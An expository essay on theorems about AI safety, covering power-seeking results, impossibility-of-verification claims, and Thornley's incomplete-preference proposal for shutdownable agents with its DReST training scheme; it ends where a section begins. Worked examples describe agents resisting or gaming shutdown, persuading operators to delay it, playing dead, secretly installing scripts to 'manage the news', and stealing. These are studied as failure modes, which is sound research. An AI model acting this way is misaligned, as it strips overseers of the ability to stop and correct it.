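Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society. Brcic and Yampolskiy include it in their survey as the most famous result about conflicts between the preferences of many people, which an AI system that serves a whole society would have to resolve. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, a rule that copies one voter's ranking whatever the others think, meets all of these conditions:

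- Transitivity: society's ranking never contains a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every voter ranks A above B, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A and B.

Someone designing a voting rule might accept an occasional cycle. Arrow's theorem implies only that a non-dictatorial rule meeting the other two conditions produces a cycle for at least one combination of votes. With three options, each voter has six possible rankings, so 100 voters can vote in $6^{100}$ ways. If they choose their rankings at random, the theorem does not rule out a voting rule that produces a cycle in only about one election in $10^{78}$.

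Gil Kalai proved in 2002 that no such rule exists if the rule treats the three options alike. Suppose society decides each pair of options with the same function $f$. It takes each voter's choice between the two, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and returns society's choice in the same code. We can write any such function as a sum of products of votes. For majority rule with three voters, the sum is

$$f = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

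The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1. Let $W$ be the part of this total that comes from single votes, which here is 3/4. It follows from Kalai's formula for the probability of a cycle that

$$\Pr(\text{cycle}) \ge \tfrac{2}{9}(1-W).$$

For majority rule with three voters, this gives 1/18, the exact probability of a cycle. If a rule produces cycles in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of elections, $W$ must be at least $1-4.5\varepsilon$. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that a function with nearly all its weight on single votes has nearly all of it on one voter. The rule therefore follows one voter's preference, or its reverse, in all but a fraction $K\varepsilon$ of choices, where the constant $K$ doesn't depend on the number of voters.

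Elchanan Mossel (2012) extended the result to any number of options and to rules that do not treat the options alike. For any $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$, again independent of the number of voters, such that any rule that satisfies independence and produces cycles with probability below $\delta$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a rule that satisfies independence and never produces cycles. The only such rules are dictatorships and a few degenerate cases, such as a rule that always puts the same option first, so a rule that nearly satisfies Arrow's conditions is close to one of these.

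But Arrow also assumes that voters may hold any combination of rankings, and the theorem does not hold without this assumption. If the options lie on a line, such as possible tax rates, and each voter prefers options closer to their favourite, majority rule with an odd number of voters never produces a cycle and is not a dictatorship. Kalai's and Mossel's results do not rule this out, because they assume that voters choose rankings at random.

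### Theorems about optimal agents

Turner and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* that, for most reward functions, optimal policies tend to take actions that keep more options open, such as avoiding shutdown. "Most" here means most of the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to different states.

Suppose a delivery robot can either shut down or go to one of three rooms and stay there. One of these four states has a reward of 50, and the others have rewards of 4, 3 and 1. The robot gets the shutdown reward once, but gets a room's reward at every step it spends there. Each later step's reward counts 10% less than the one before, so staying in a room forever is worth ten times the room's reward.

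There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four states. In six of them, the shutdown state gets the reward of 50. Shutting down is then worth 50 and the best room is worth 40, so an optimal robot shuts down. In the other 18, a room gets the 50 and is worth 500, while shutting down is worth at most 4, so an optimal robot avoids shutdown.

Training does not produce exactly optimal systems. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide a trained system's shortfall into three parts:

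- Approximation error: no network of the chosen architecture can represent the best possible function.
- Estimation error: the training data are finite and differ from what the system will meet in use.
- Optimisation error: the algorithm stops before it finds the best parameters for the data it has.

None of these can be negative, so the system is optimal only if all three are zero. Maier and colleagues do not find this reassuring because, they argue, strongly optimising a slightly wrong objective can make a system act against its developers' intentions. If a system isn't optimal, there is one less reason to expect it to seek power, but that is not evidence that it is safe.

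The counting argument does not require the agent to be optimal. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces that assumption with a condition on how an agent's choices change when its rewards are rearranged. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) restates the theorem. Suppose there are $n$ ways to rearrange the rewards, each of which turns any reward function that makes the agent favour shutdown into one that makes it favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose also that no two of these ways ever produce the same reward function. Then, among all the rearrangements of any reward function, those that make the agent favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that make it favour shutdown by at least $n$ to one.

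Favouring an action here only means taking it with higher probability. Suppose the robot picks its best option 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. It is far from optimal, but it still favours avoidance in the same 18 cases out of 24.

The theorem counts reward functions, but people often want to know about trained agents. Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that an agent trained with a reward need not end up pursuing it. Krakovna and Kramar cite the essay as one reason why the earlier theorems do not immediately imply that a trained agent will seek power. Another reason is that developers use training to shape an agent's goals to their preferences, so the goals are not picked at random from all possible reward functions.

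*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* proves an approximate theorem about near-optimal agents that accept shutdown. The theorem assumes an environment in which every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal shuts down in fewer than $N$ steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal then shuts down in fewer than $N+1$ steps, provided that it does not "play dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down.

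One could at least check for near-optimality in a narrow setting such as chess. But according to the paper, it is extremely unlikely that anyone will ever build a near-optimal agent for real-world goals.

### When every goal that fits the training is equally likely

Krakovna and Kramar try to connect counting reward functions with predicting what a trained agent will do. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function. This function can differ from the one the developers used, as long as it makes the agent's behaviour during training optimal. They call the set of all such functions the training-compatible goal set, and assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any function in it.

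The agent then reaches a new state from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training. It can shut down or do something else. Since the agent never visited the states it can now reach during training, their rewards made no difference to its behaviour there. We can therefore swap those rewards with one another, and the resulting goal will still be in the training-compatible goal set.

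In the robot example, suppose the shutdown state and the three rooms are all new, and a reward function gives shutdown a reward of 50 and the rooms 4, 3 and 1. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and any one of the rooms, the robot prefers to stay in that room. For each reward function that favours shutdown, there are therefore three equally likely ones that do not, so the robot avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 3/4.

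The general theorem replaces the rooms with recurrent states, which are states that the agent can keep returning to. If $n$ of them are worth visiting repeatedly at the agent's rate of discounting, then at least a fraction

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With 99 such states, this is 99%.

Besides equal likelihood, Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions, and the theorem holds up much better when some of these fail than when others do. The patience assumption can weaken gradually. A recurrent state counts towards $n$ only if its discounted number of visits is above 1. For a room that takes 30 steps to reach, that number is about 0.5 if the robot discounts by 10% a step, so the room doesn't count, but about 4.5 if it discounts by 5%, so the room does. As the agent becomes less patient, fewer rooms count and the bound falls.

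The assumption that rewards are never negative is more fragile. Subtracting 60 from every reward in the example gives the four new states rewards of $-10$, $-56$, $-57$ and $-59$. Even the best possible room is then worth $-100$ if the robot stays there forever, while shutting down is worth $-59$ at worst. The robot therefore shuts down in all 24 cases instead of six. If every training run lasted equally long, the subtraction would have lowered every policy's score by the same amount, so the new reward function would fit the training just as well as the old one. The theorem's conclusion depends on excluding the new function by assumption.

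Equal likelihood can fail by degrees. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is up to $w$ times as likely as any of the goals that we get from it by a swap. The same argument then shows that the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least

$$\frac{n}{n+w}.$$

If $w$ is 1, we have the original theorem. With three rooms, the bound falls from 75% to 50% when $w=3$ and to about 3% when $w=100$. The theorem therefore remains informative when the bias in training is small compared with the number of recurrent states, but a strong bias towards accepting shutdown makes it nearly uninformative.

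Thorstad argues that the bias is strong. He asks us to imagine finding an unattended albino snake. Most of us would walk away, even though the situation is new to us, because we have learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. If all goals that fit our past behaviour were equally likely, we would be as likely to steal the snake as to walk away, and each further option, such as using it to scare children, would make walking away less likely. Thorstad points out that leading AI systems learn to respond to features such as theft, so one that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably leave the albino snake alone too. A model that has learned to comply with shutdown requests may also do so in a new setting.

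This is a strong objection to equal likelihood. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent has either visited a state or has no information about it, but a neural network that has learned general features can apply them to states it has not visited. The number of recurrent states is also somewhat arbitrary. If we describe one of the robot's rooms as two half-rooms, and the robot can stay in either, the number rises from three to four and the bound rises from 75% to 80%, although nothing about the robot or its training has changed.

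But an agent that generalises may still generalise wrongly. Krakovna and Kramar's example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When experimenters moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end. As the theorem assumes, training had not settled which goal the agent would learn. Yet the agent did not act as if the new states had arbitrary rewards. It followed a simple feature that had always coincided with success. This is the kind of generalisation Thorstad describes, applied to the wrong feature.

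Thorstad accepts a related worry that current training may give systems too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks. A defender of a version of the theorem could argue from this that $w$ is small for shutdown in particular. That argument would need evidence about how training generalises, which the theorem does not provide.

The no free lunch theorems rest on a similar assumption. They show that every learning algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible learning problems with equal weight. In practice, some algorithms do far better than others because the problems people give them have structure, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that there are "free lunches" once we assume some structure.

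### Procedures that have to work for every system

Another group of theorems is about checking systems. Rice's theorem generalises Turing's undecidability result to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Applied to safety, it implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is safe. Particular programs can still be assessed. A program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to check, and engineers can design a larger program so that it comes with a proof that it is safe.

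Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines results of this type into a trilemma. No procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of the following properties, if alignment means correct behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: its running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the system.

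The argument has a computational part and a statistical part. The computational part applies Rice's theorem to architectures that can simulate any computer program. Agarwal acknowledges that this does not cover deployed LLMs, because they have fixed context windows and finite-precision arithmetic. For these, the paper relies on an earlier proof that checking even simple properties of a standard neural network is NP-hard. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so some networks may still be easy to check, including the ones that training produces.

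The statistical part is that a procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system might behave well on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that outputs 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. The system is aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so they give the same results on any test that misses this interval.

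But a tester who knew the definition of alignment would try the input 0.05. The system with a threshold of 0.04 would output 1, and the other would output 0. The procedure also has access to the system's parameters, so it could read $\theta$ directly. The proof assumes that a procedure can use only the results of tests. For a large network with a hidden trigger, testers may not know where to look, so the argument is a good one against relying on tests alone, but it does not rule out procedures that analyse the parameters.

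Agarwal's own experiment applies such a procedure, interval bound propagation, to a small network that is supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The method passes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the output. It certified a part covering 49% of the region, which contains infinitely many inputs, but was inconclusive for parts covering 64% or more.

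The paper concedes that some verification is practical in bounded domains. Exact solvers are sound and complete for simple properties of bounded networks. Their worst-case running time is exponential, but they are practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers. Faster methods such as interval bound propagation can certify behaviour within a limited range of inputs. Developers who accept a small probability of certifying a bad system can use statistical tests. Agarwal thinks the harder problem is making sure that the range of inputs covers what the system will meet in use.

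*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes stronger claims, including that perfect AI safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Like *No Certificate for Alignment*, it is a single-author preprint that lists no journal or conference, so the proofs are worth checking.

The clearest of these theorems concerns verification. Given a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables, we can build a policy that acts safely on exactly those settings that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true under all $2^m$ settings. Nobody knows a method that checks this quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, no method can quickly check every policy for perfect safety either.

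Yao extends the result to policies that may fail occasionally, but only if the tolerated failure rate is below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of variables in the formula. If the formula is false somewhere, it is false for at least one of the $2^m$ settings, and the proof relies on distinguishing that rate from zero. Since $2^{-30}$ is slightly less than one in a billion, the proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for formulas with fewer than 30 variables. This contradicts the paper's claim that the failure rate required for high-stakes uses, about one in a billion, is within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

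If testers can draw inputs at random from those the system will receive, and can recognise a failure, about three billion tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. A system making 1,000 decisions a second, as in Yao's example, would complete that many tests in about 35 days. The hardness result therefore no longer applies once we allow a fixed rate of failure, however small.

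Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare, and replies that a capable system with bad goals will search for the situations in which safeguards fail and may also behave well during tests. This is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs, and it weakens the case for random testing. But the hardness proof also takes the worst case over systems, since the verifier has to handle policies built from arbitrary logical formulas. A developer's particular policy may therefore be easy to check, unless something in its training made it hard.

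Another of Yao's theorems, that the set of safe networks has measure zero, has an unsound proof. If the theorem were true, a randomly drawn network would have no chance of being safe. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change to a network's parameters can push its safety margin from above the required minimum to below it. But Yao also treats the margin as a continuous function of the parameters, so a small enough change leaves it above the minimum, and the network has a neighbourhood of safe ones around it.

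The paper's own simulation also suggests this. Of 50,000 random linear policies, about 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold. Safe policies were rare, but if they had formed a set of measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

Yao also says that verification can remain feasible for bounded systems if their expressive power is limited. In both papers, then, the impossibility depends on how demanding the guarantee is.

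Brcic and Yampolskiy found a similar dependence on assumptions in the results they surveyed. One result is that, for certain decisions, an AI system cannot give an explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. But this result treats an explanation as a proof, and a doctor can explain a diagnosis to a patient without proving it. Another result is that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter system will do. This does not rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough, and Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

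Their most striking example is a proof that people cannot control a superior intelligence. The proof covers only explicit control, in which the system carries out orders literally, and it relies on self-referential orders. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that it applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to people's control over themselves. Since people control one another and themselves well enough for many purposes, the theorem cannot rule out the kind of control we need over AI.

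### Assumptions that someone can measure

These cases suggest testing any impossibility theorem about AI by asking whether a version of it holds under assumptions that someone can measure on a trained system. Kalai's version of Arrow's theorem passes a similar test for voting rules, because one can estimate how often a rule produces cycles by simulating elections. A theorem about all programs, or about all goals weighted equally, fails the test as stated.

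*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* comes closer to trained systems with a second result, which is meant to cover LLMs. The result assumes a limit on how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the numerical representation of its input changes, but not that the model is optimal or has a reward function. This assumption limits how much less likely the model becomes to shut down when the inputs in use differ slightly from those in testing. Developers can estimate how quickly a trained model's output probabilities change, but a guaranteed limit is harder to get.

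One could try something similar for Krakovna and Kramar's theorem by measuring $w$. Suppose experimenters train the robot 1,000 times with different random seeds, put each trained robot in a new nine-room building, and find that 690 shut down and 310 do not. If the robots are pursuing goals as the theorem assumes, then the goals that favour shutdown are on average at least $9 \times 690/310 \approx 20$ times as likely as their swapped versions.

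The experimenters don't need the theorem for that building, since they have already counted. It would be useful if $w$ stayed near 20 in other buildings, because the formula would then predict that at least 98% of the robots in a building with 1,000 rooms would avoid shutdown. If $w$ grew with the number of rooms, as we would expect if the robots had learned a general habit of shutting down, the formula would predict very little.

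## Incomplete preferences as a design for an agent that accepts shutdown

Thornley's second theorem, that a useful agent will usually care when it shuts down, holds only for agents with complete preferences. An agent with preferential gaps could care a great deal about how well it works before shutdown and still have no preference about when it shuts down. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

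Suppose a delivery robot can end up with any of four trajectories, two short and two long.

| Shutdown at noon | Shutdown in the evening |
|---|---|
| $s_1$: 5 parcels delivered | $l_1$: 10 parcels delivered |
| $s_2$: 4 parcels delivered | $l_2$: 9 parcels delivered |

If the robot satisfies POST, it prefers the upper trajectory in each column to the lower one, and has no preference between trajectories in different columns.

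The robot must have a gap between $s_2$ and $l_2$. If it were indifferent, it would always choose $s_1$ over $l_2$, because $s_1$ is $s_2$ with one more parcel. But a POST-agent will sometimes choose $l_2$. On Thornley's definition, an agent is indifferent between two options only if every improvement or worsening of either one would settle the choice. So a single improvement that doesn't settle it shows a gap, but no finite number of tests can establish indifference.

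### From POST to Neutrality

If allowing and resisting shutdown led to trajectories of different known lengths, a POST-agent would choose between them at random, and would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that competent agents never face such a choice, because they are never certain how long they will run. Early shutdown might be 1% likely if the agent resists and 99% likely if it allows shutdown, but the probability is never zero. If an agent that updates by conditioning on evidence gave some length zero probability, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would bet against that length on any terms.

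The agent is therefore always choosing between what Thornley calls same-length lotteries, which give positive probability to the same set of lengths. He needs a version of POST for lotteries, on which the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. To derive it from POST, he adds three conditions:

- Negative Dominance: if the agent prefers lottery $X$ to lottery $Y$, it prefers some possible trajectory of $X$ to some possible trajectory of $Y$.
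- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never form a cycle.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if the agent has a preference between any two lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, then it also prefers one option to another whenever the first is sufficiently likely to give a trajectory it prefers and certain not to give one it disprefers.

If two lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common, POST implies that the agent has no preference between any trajectory of one and any trajectory of the other. Negative Dominance then implies that it has no preference between the lotteries.

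Thornley shows that a preference between lotteries that partly overlap would lead to a cycle. Suppose an agent's goal is to earn money, and one of three equally likely events will determine how much it earns and whether its trajectory is short or long. Suppose also that a two-thirds chance counts as sufficiently likely.

| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
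| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Option A earns more than B in events 1 and 2, where both trajectories are short. In event 3 the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. Non-Arbitrariness then implies that it prefers A to B overall. In the same way, it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, which violates Acyclicity. With more events, Thornley can construct a similar cycle however high the required probability is.

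Non-Arbitrariness is the least secure of the three conditions, since a trained network might have a few isolated preferences that fit no pattern. But Thornley does not rely on it, because he thinks developers could train for the lottery version directly. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests DReST, the reward function designed for this kind of training.

The next step needs a condition that Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. He imagines an ice cream shop where the spin of a wheel decides which flavour you get. You have no preference between any of the flavours. The seller offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice for a dollar, and you turn the offer down. Formally, take two lotteries

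$$X = p_1X_1 + \dots + p_nX_n, \qquad Y = q_1Y_1 + \dots + q_nY_n$$

in which every probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent has no preference between any of the $X_i$, ranks each $X_i$ at least as high as the corresponding $Y_i$, and prefers at least one $X_i$ to its $Y_i$, then it prefers $X$ to $Y$. The probabilities in $Y$ can differ from those in $X$ in any way.

To derive Neutrality, let $X_i$ be what $X$ gives if the trajectory has the $i$th possible length, and define $Y_i$ in the same way. The agent has no preference between the different $X_i$, because they have different lengths. So if it ranks every $X_i$ at least as high as $Y_i$, and at least one $X_i$ higher, it chooses $X$, however much $Y$ would change the probabilities of the lengths. This is why Thornley can say that a Neutral agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown.

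Thornley expects training to make an agent averse to spending resources to make one outcome more likely than another when it prefers neither. Suppose an agent that fetches coffee picks at random between two identical cups. If it starts bribing the barista to hand it the right-hand cup, it wastes the user's money and its trainers will correct it. This argument is weaker for trajectory lengths, because the user usually does care whether the agent runs long enough to finish its work. Ordinary rewards for finished work could teach the agent to spend resources to run longer.

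### A speech that may be cut short

Suppose an agent is drafting a speech, and its operator will shut it down either early or late. The agent can put all its effort into the speech or divert some of it to persuading the operator to wait. The table gives the draft's score at shutdown.

| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
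| Persuade the operator | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will persuade the operator. A Neutral agent compares the two actions separately for early and late shutdown. Leaving the timing alone scores 4 instead of 3 if shutdown comes early, and 9 instead of 8 if it comes late, so the Neutral agent always leaves it alone. It needs no false beliefs to do this, and may know that persuasion would work.

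If persuasion cost nothing, the scores at each length would be equal and Neutrality would not settle the choice. Thornley therefore needs two more conditions to show that the agent never resists:

- Resisting Shutdown is Costly: for every available way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that gives positive probability to the same lengths, and that the agent ranks at least as high at every length and higher at one or more.
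- Maximality: the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the options that remain.

Thornley thinks that in almost all situations, resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have put toward its goals. One exception is an agent that resists by accident, for example by building a factory on top of its own shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Developers can guard against this by setting up several separate ways to shut the agent down.

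A harder exception is an agent that treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose the agent persuades the operator, is still running late in the day, and concludes that it is unusually persuasive. It might then expect its speech to score 12 instead of 8. Persuasion is now worse if shutdown comes early but better if it comes late, so Neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley replies that surviving without interfering would be good news too, since it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent work. He also argues that surviving after very little effort is stronger evidence of power than surviving after a lot, so an agent that did resist would make only a feeble attempt. Both replies are predictions about what future agents will believe, and neither is part of the proof.

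Neutrality also leaves many ordinary choices unsettled. Suppose an agent can earn \$1 now, or nothing now and \$3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late. Thornley extends Neutrality to a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the expected utility of each option at every length and ignores how likely each length is. The first option scores $1 + 1 = 2$ and the second $0 + 3 = 3$, so the agent chooses the second. Deriving Neutrality+ also requires the agent to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including Completeness, among lotteries over trajectories of a single length. The agent must also satisfy Transitivity and a version of the premise about shifting probability between equally good outcomes, and training must fix how the agent weighs a gain at one length against a gain at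 another.

Thorstad objects that this way of choosing resembles a bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would be richer if you hadn't paid. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley replies, using a similar case about paying someone to protect your car, that such reasoning goes wrong only for people who would rather pay and keep the car intact than save the money and find it damaged. A POST-agent has no such preference, because it does not prefer a late speech that scores 8 to an early one that scores 4.

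Thornley's reply shows that the agent is consistent, but its users may still lose a great deal, which is Thorstad's main complaint. If we add 1,000 points to both late scores, leaving the timing alone has an expected score of 406 and persuasion has 706.5, yet the Neutral agent still declines to persuade. Thornley admits that Neutral agents can also be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn \$1 honestly with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal \$2 with a 99% chance of it. Either way, it earns another \$100 if it is still running afterwards. The agent steals, which lowers the expected total from \$100 to \$3. Thornley answers that people can shut down a reckless agent and retrain it to care about theft. How serious these losses are depends partly on how often an agent can legitimately extend its own running time.

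### Whether preference gaps lead to bad choices

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that capable agents will tend to get rid of their preference gaps. They develop a suggestion by Nate Soares, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can model an agent with preference gaps as a committee in which each member maximises its own utility function.
2. The committee turns down a swap if any member ranks the new option below the current one.
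3. A committee that follows this rule sometimes misses a gain that every member would welcome.
4. The members can do better by agreeing in advance when each of them will give way.
5. A capable agent will make the equivalent change to itself, by committing to a plan or modifying its preferences.
6. After this change, it acts as if its preferences were complete.

Suppose an agent holds a standard train ticket and has a preference gap between trains and flights. Somebody offers to swap the ticket for a flight, and would then swap the flight for a first-class train ticket. The committee member who prefers trains vetoes the first swap, so the agent keeps its standard ticket. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (accepting both swaps) would have given it something it prefers.

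Thornley accepts this example, but in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* he points out that it relies on a "myopic veto rule". An agent with preference gaps can follow a different rule and look further ahead.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes such a rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent rules out any plan still open to it that is worse than another, or exactly as good as one it has already ruled out. Among those left, it avoids any plan that was worse than another at an earlier step. It can then choose freely. In the train ticket example, the agent rules out keeping the standard seat, because first class is available, and ends up with either the flight or the first-class seat. If it had given up the standard seat for the flight and somebody then offered it a worse train seat, it would refuse, because it could have kept the standard seat.

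Petersen proves several theorems about agents that follow this rule. They assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it ranks each option at least as high as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. If the agent knows what each choice leads to, it never ends up with an outcome when it could have reached one it strictly prefers. The result extends to uncertain outcomes. If the agent makes a new plan at every step, the theorem also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This requirement isn't needed if the agent instead reasons backwards from the end of the decision problem.

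These theorems show that preference gaps need not force an agent into dominated choices. The committee needs its contracts only because of the veto in step 2, which Petersen's agent does not use. But the theorems do not show that a trained agent with preference gaps would follow Petersen's rule.

### Whether plans made in advance close the gaps

An agent might avoid dominated choices by gradually acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling and defines it as repeated choices reducing the options the agent finds acceptable. Petersen argues that trammelling does not occur if the agent can foresee its choices, even if only as possibilities with some probability. For example, a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might start walking towards the hay. We can then predict where it will stop, but it could equally well have set off towards the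 water. This part of the reply is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

Petersen proves theorems about agents that face choices they had never considered, in settings without chance events. If the new choices bring no new outcomes, there is no trammelling. If they do, trammelling may occur, but the agent can still choose freely between at least one outcome from each comparability class. A comparability class is a set of outcomes that the agent can compare with one another but not with anything outside the set. If a POST-agent can compare all trajectories of the same length, each length is a class, so the agent can still choose freely between at least one trajectory of each length.

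In a discussion below Petersen's article, Wentworth replied that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan, and that the agent then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. If the plan involves nobody pressing the shutdown button, the agent might stop people from pressing it. Petersen answered that it matters whether several plans were acceptable at the outset, because if they were, the agent does not mind probability moving between them. He added that Thornley's other conditions determine what the agent does about the button. Wentworth eventually reduced the dispute to whether a capable agent following Petersen's rule would spend resources to make shutdown come earlier or later. Petersen saw no sign that it would, but had not yet worked out how an agent satisfying both his rule and Thornley's conditions would behave.

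Neutrality rules out such spending when the agent's only options are to leave the timing alone or spend resources to change it, but it does not rule out every plan the agent could make in advance. Wentworth worried that the committee members might trade, so that the agent brings shutdown forward in some situations and delays it in others. We can construct such a trade for a Neutral agent. Suppose the speech-drafting agent does not yet know whether its topic will be familiar or unfamiliar, and the two are equally likely. If it leaves the timing alone, the operator shuts it down early half the time, whatever the topic.

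| Topic | Score at early shutdown | Score at late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 10 |

The agent could install a script that makes early shutdown 90% likely for a familiar topic and 10% likely for an unfamiliar one. The overall chance of early shutdown is still 50%, but the average score at early shutdown rises from 5 to 7.4 because most of the early speeches are now on familiar topics. The average score at late shutdown rises from 9.5 to 9.9. A Neutral agent will install the script, even if doing so lowers its score by 0.4 at each length. If it already knew the topic, it would not accept a lower score to change the timing.

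Thornley calls plans of this kind "managing the news" and acknowledges that Neutral agents have an incentive to make them. In his example, an agent builds a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if a coin lands heads. The robot raises the average score at only one length, so Neutrality no longer favours building it if doing so uses any resources. The script raises the average at both lengths, so the incentive remains even if the script uses a few resources. Thornley also argues that an agent can manage the news only if it can bind itself in advance, and that it would do so in the way that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. How reassuring this is depends on how few resources an agent needs to hide a few lines of code.

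This behaviour violates a standard axiom called Independence, which implies that if an agent would refuse a change whichever topic it drew, it should also refuse the change before it knows the topic. Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over same-length lotteries, which on Thornley's account are the only options it will face in use, so Completeness is no longer the issue. The agent's preference gaps matter because they lead it to learn, in training, to ignore how likely each length is. Petersen's theorems therefore do not remove every reason for the agent to change itself. Thornley recognises that violating Independence can also expose an agent to sequences of trades that leave it worse off, and that the agent might modify its preferences to avoid them. He expects such modifications to be difficult, resource-intensive and easy to notice.

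Whether he is right depends on what the agent can do to itself and how closely people watch it, so no theorem about consistent preferences can settle the question. Training could also close the gaps without any decision by the agent. If developers instil POST and then keep rewarding finished work, each update may push the agent towards preferring longer trajectories whenever extra time earns more reward.

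## Attempts to train agents with incomplete preferences

When an agent that satisfies POST can choose how long it runs, it chooses at random, and then works as well as it can in the time it has. Ordinary rewards train only the second behavior. If a longer run lets the agent do more work, it gets more reward by choosing the longer run every time, and so acquires a preference about when it shuts down. The reward function DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) counteracts this by giving less reward for a length that the agent has already chosen often.

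### How the reward works

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried DReST on simple agents that move around a grid and collect coins. The agent plays the same short game many times in a row. In the $i$th run of such a series, the reward for collecting a coin is

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where:

- $c$ is the value of the coin.
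- $m$ is the highest total value the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose.
- $k$ is the number of lengths it can choose from.
- $a$ is the number of earlier runs in the series in which it chose the same length.
- $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by $m$ means that a perfect run earns 1 before the multiplier, whether it is short or long. The term $(i-1)/k$ is the number of times each length would have come up so far if the agent had chosen them all equally often. The multiplier is therefore below 1 for a length the agent has chosen more often than that, and above 1 for a length it has chosen less often.

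Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent is starting its third run after choosing the long length twice. If it chooses long again, $a$ is 2 and the multiplier is $0.9^{2-1}=0.9$. If it chooses short, $a$ is 0 and the multiplier is $0.9^{0-1}\approx1.11$. So a perfect short run earns about 23% more reward than a perfect long one.

The agent must not remember its earlier choices or be able to tell one run from another. If it could, it would get the most reward by always choosing the length it had chosen less often so far. Each length would still come up half the time, but the agent would make every choice with certainty, so on Thornley's behavioural definition it would have a preference each time. An agent without a memory faces the same situation at the start of every run, so it can vary its choices only by randomising. Standard versions of learning algorithms that estimate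 each action's value and take the best one cannot learn to randomise. Thornley and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

### The theorem about optimal policies

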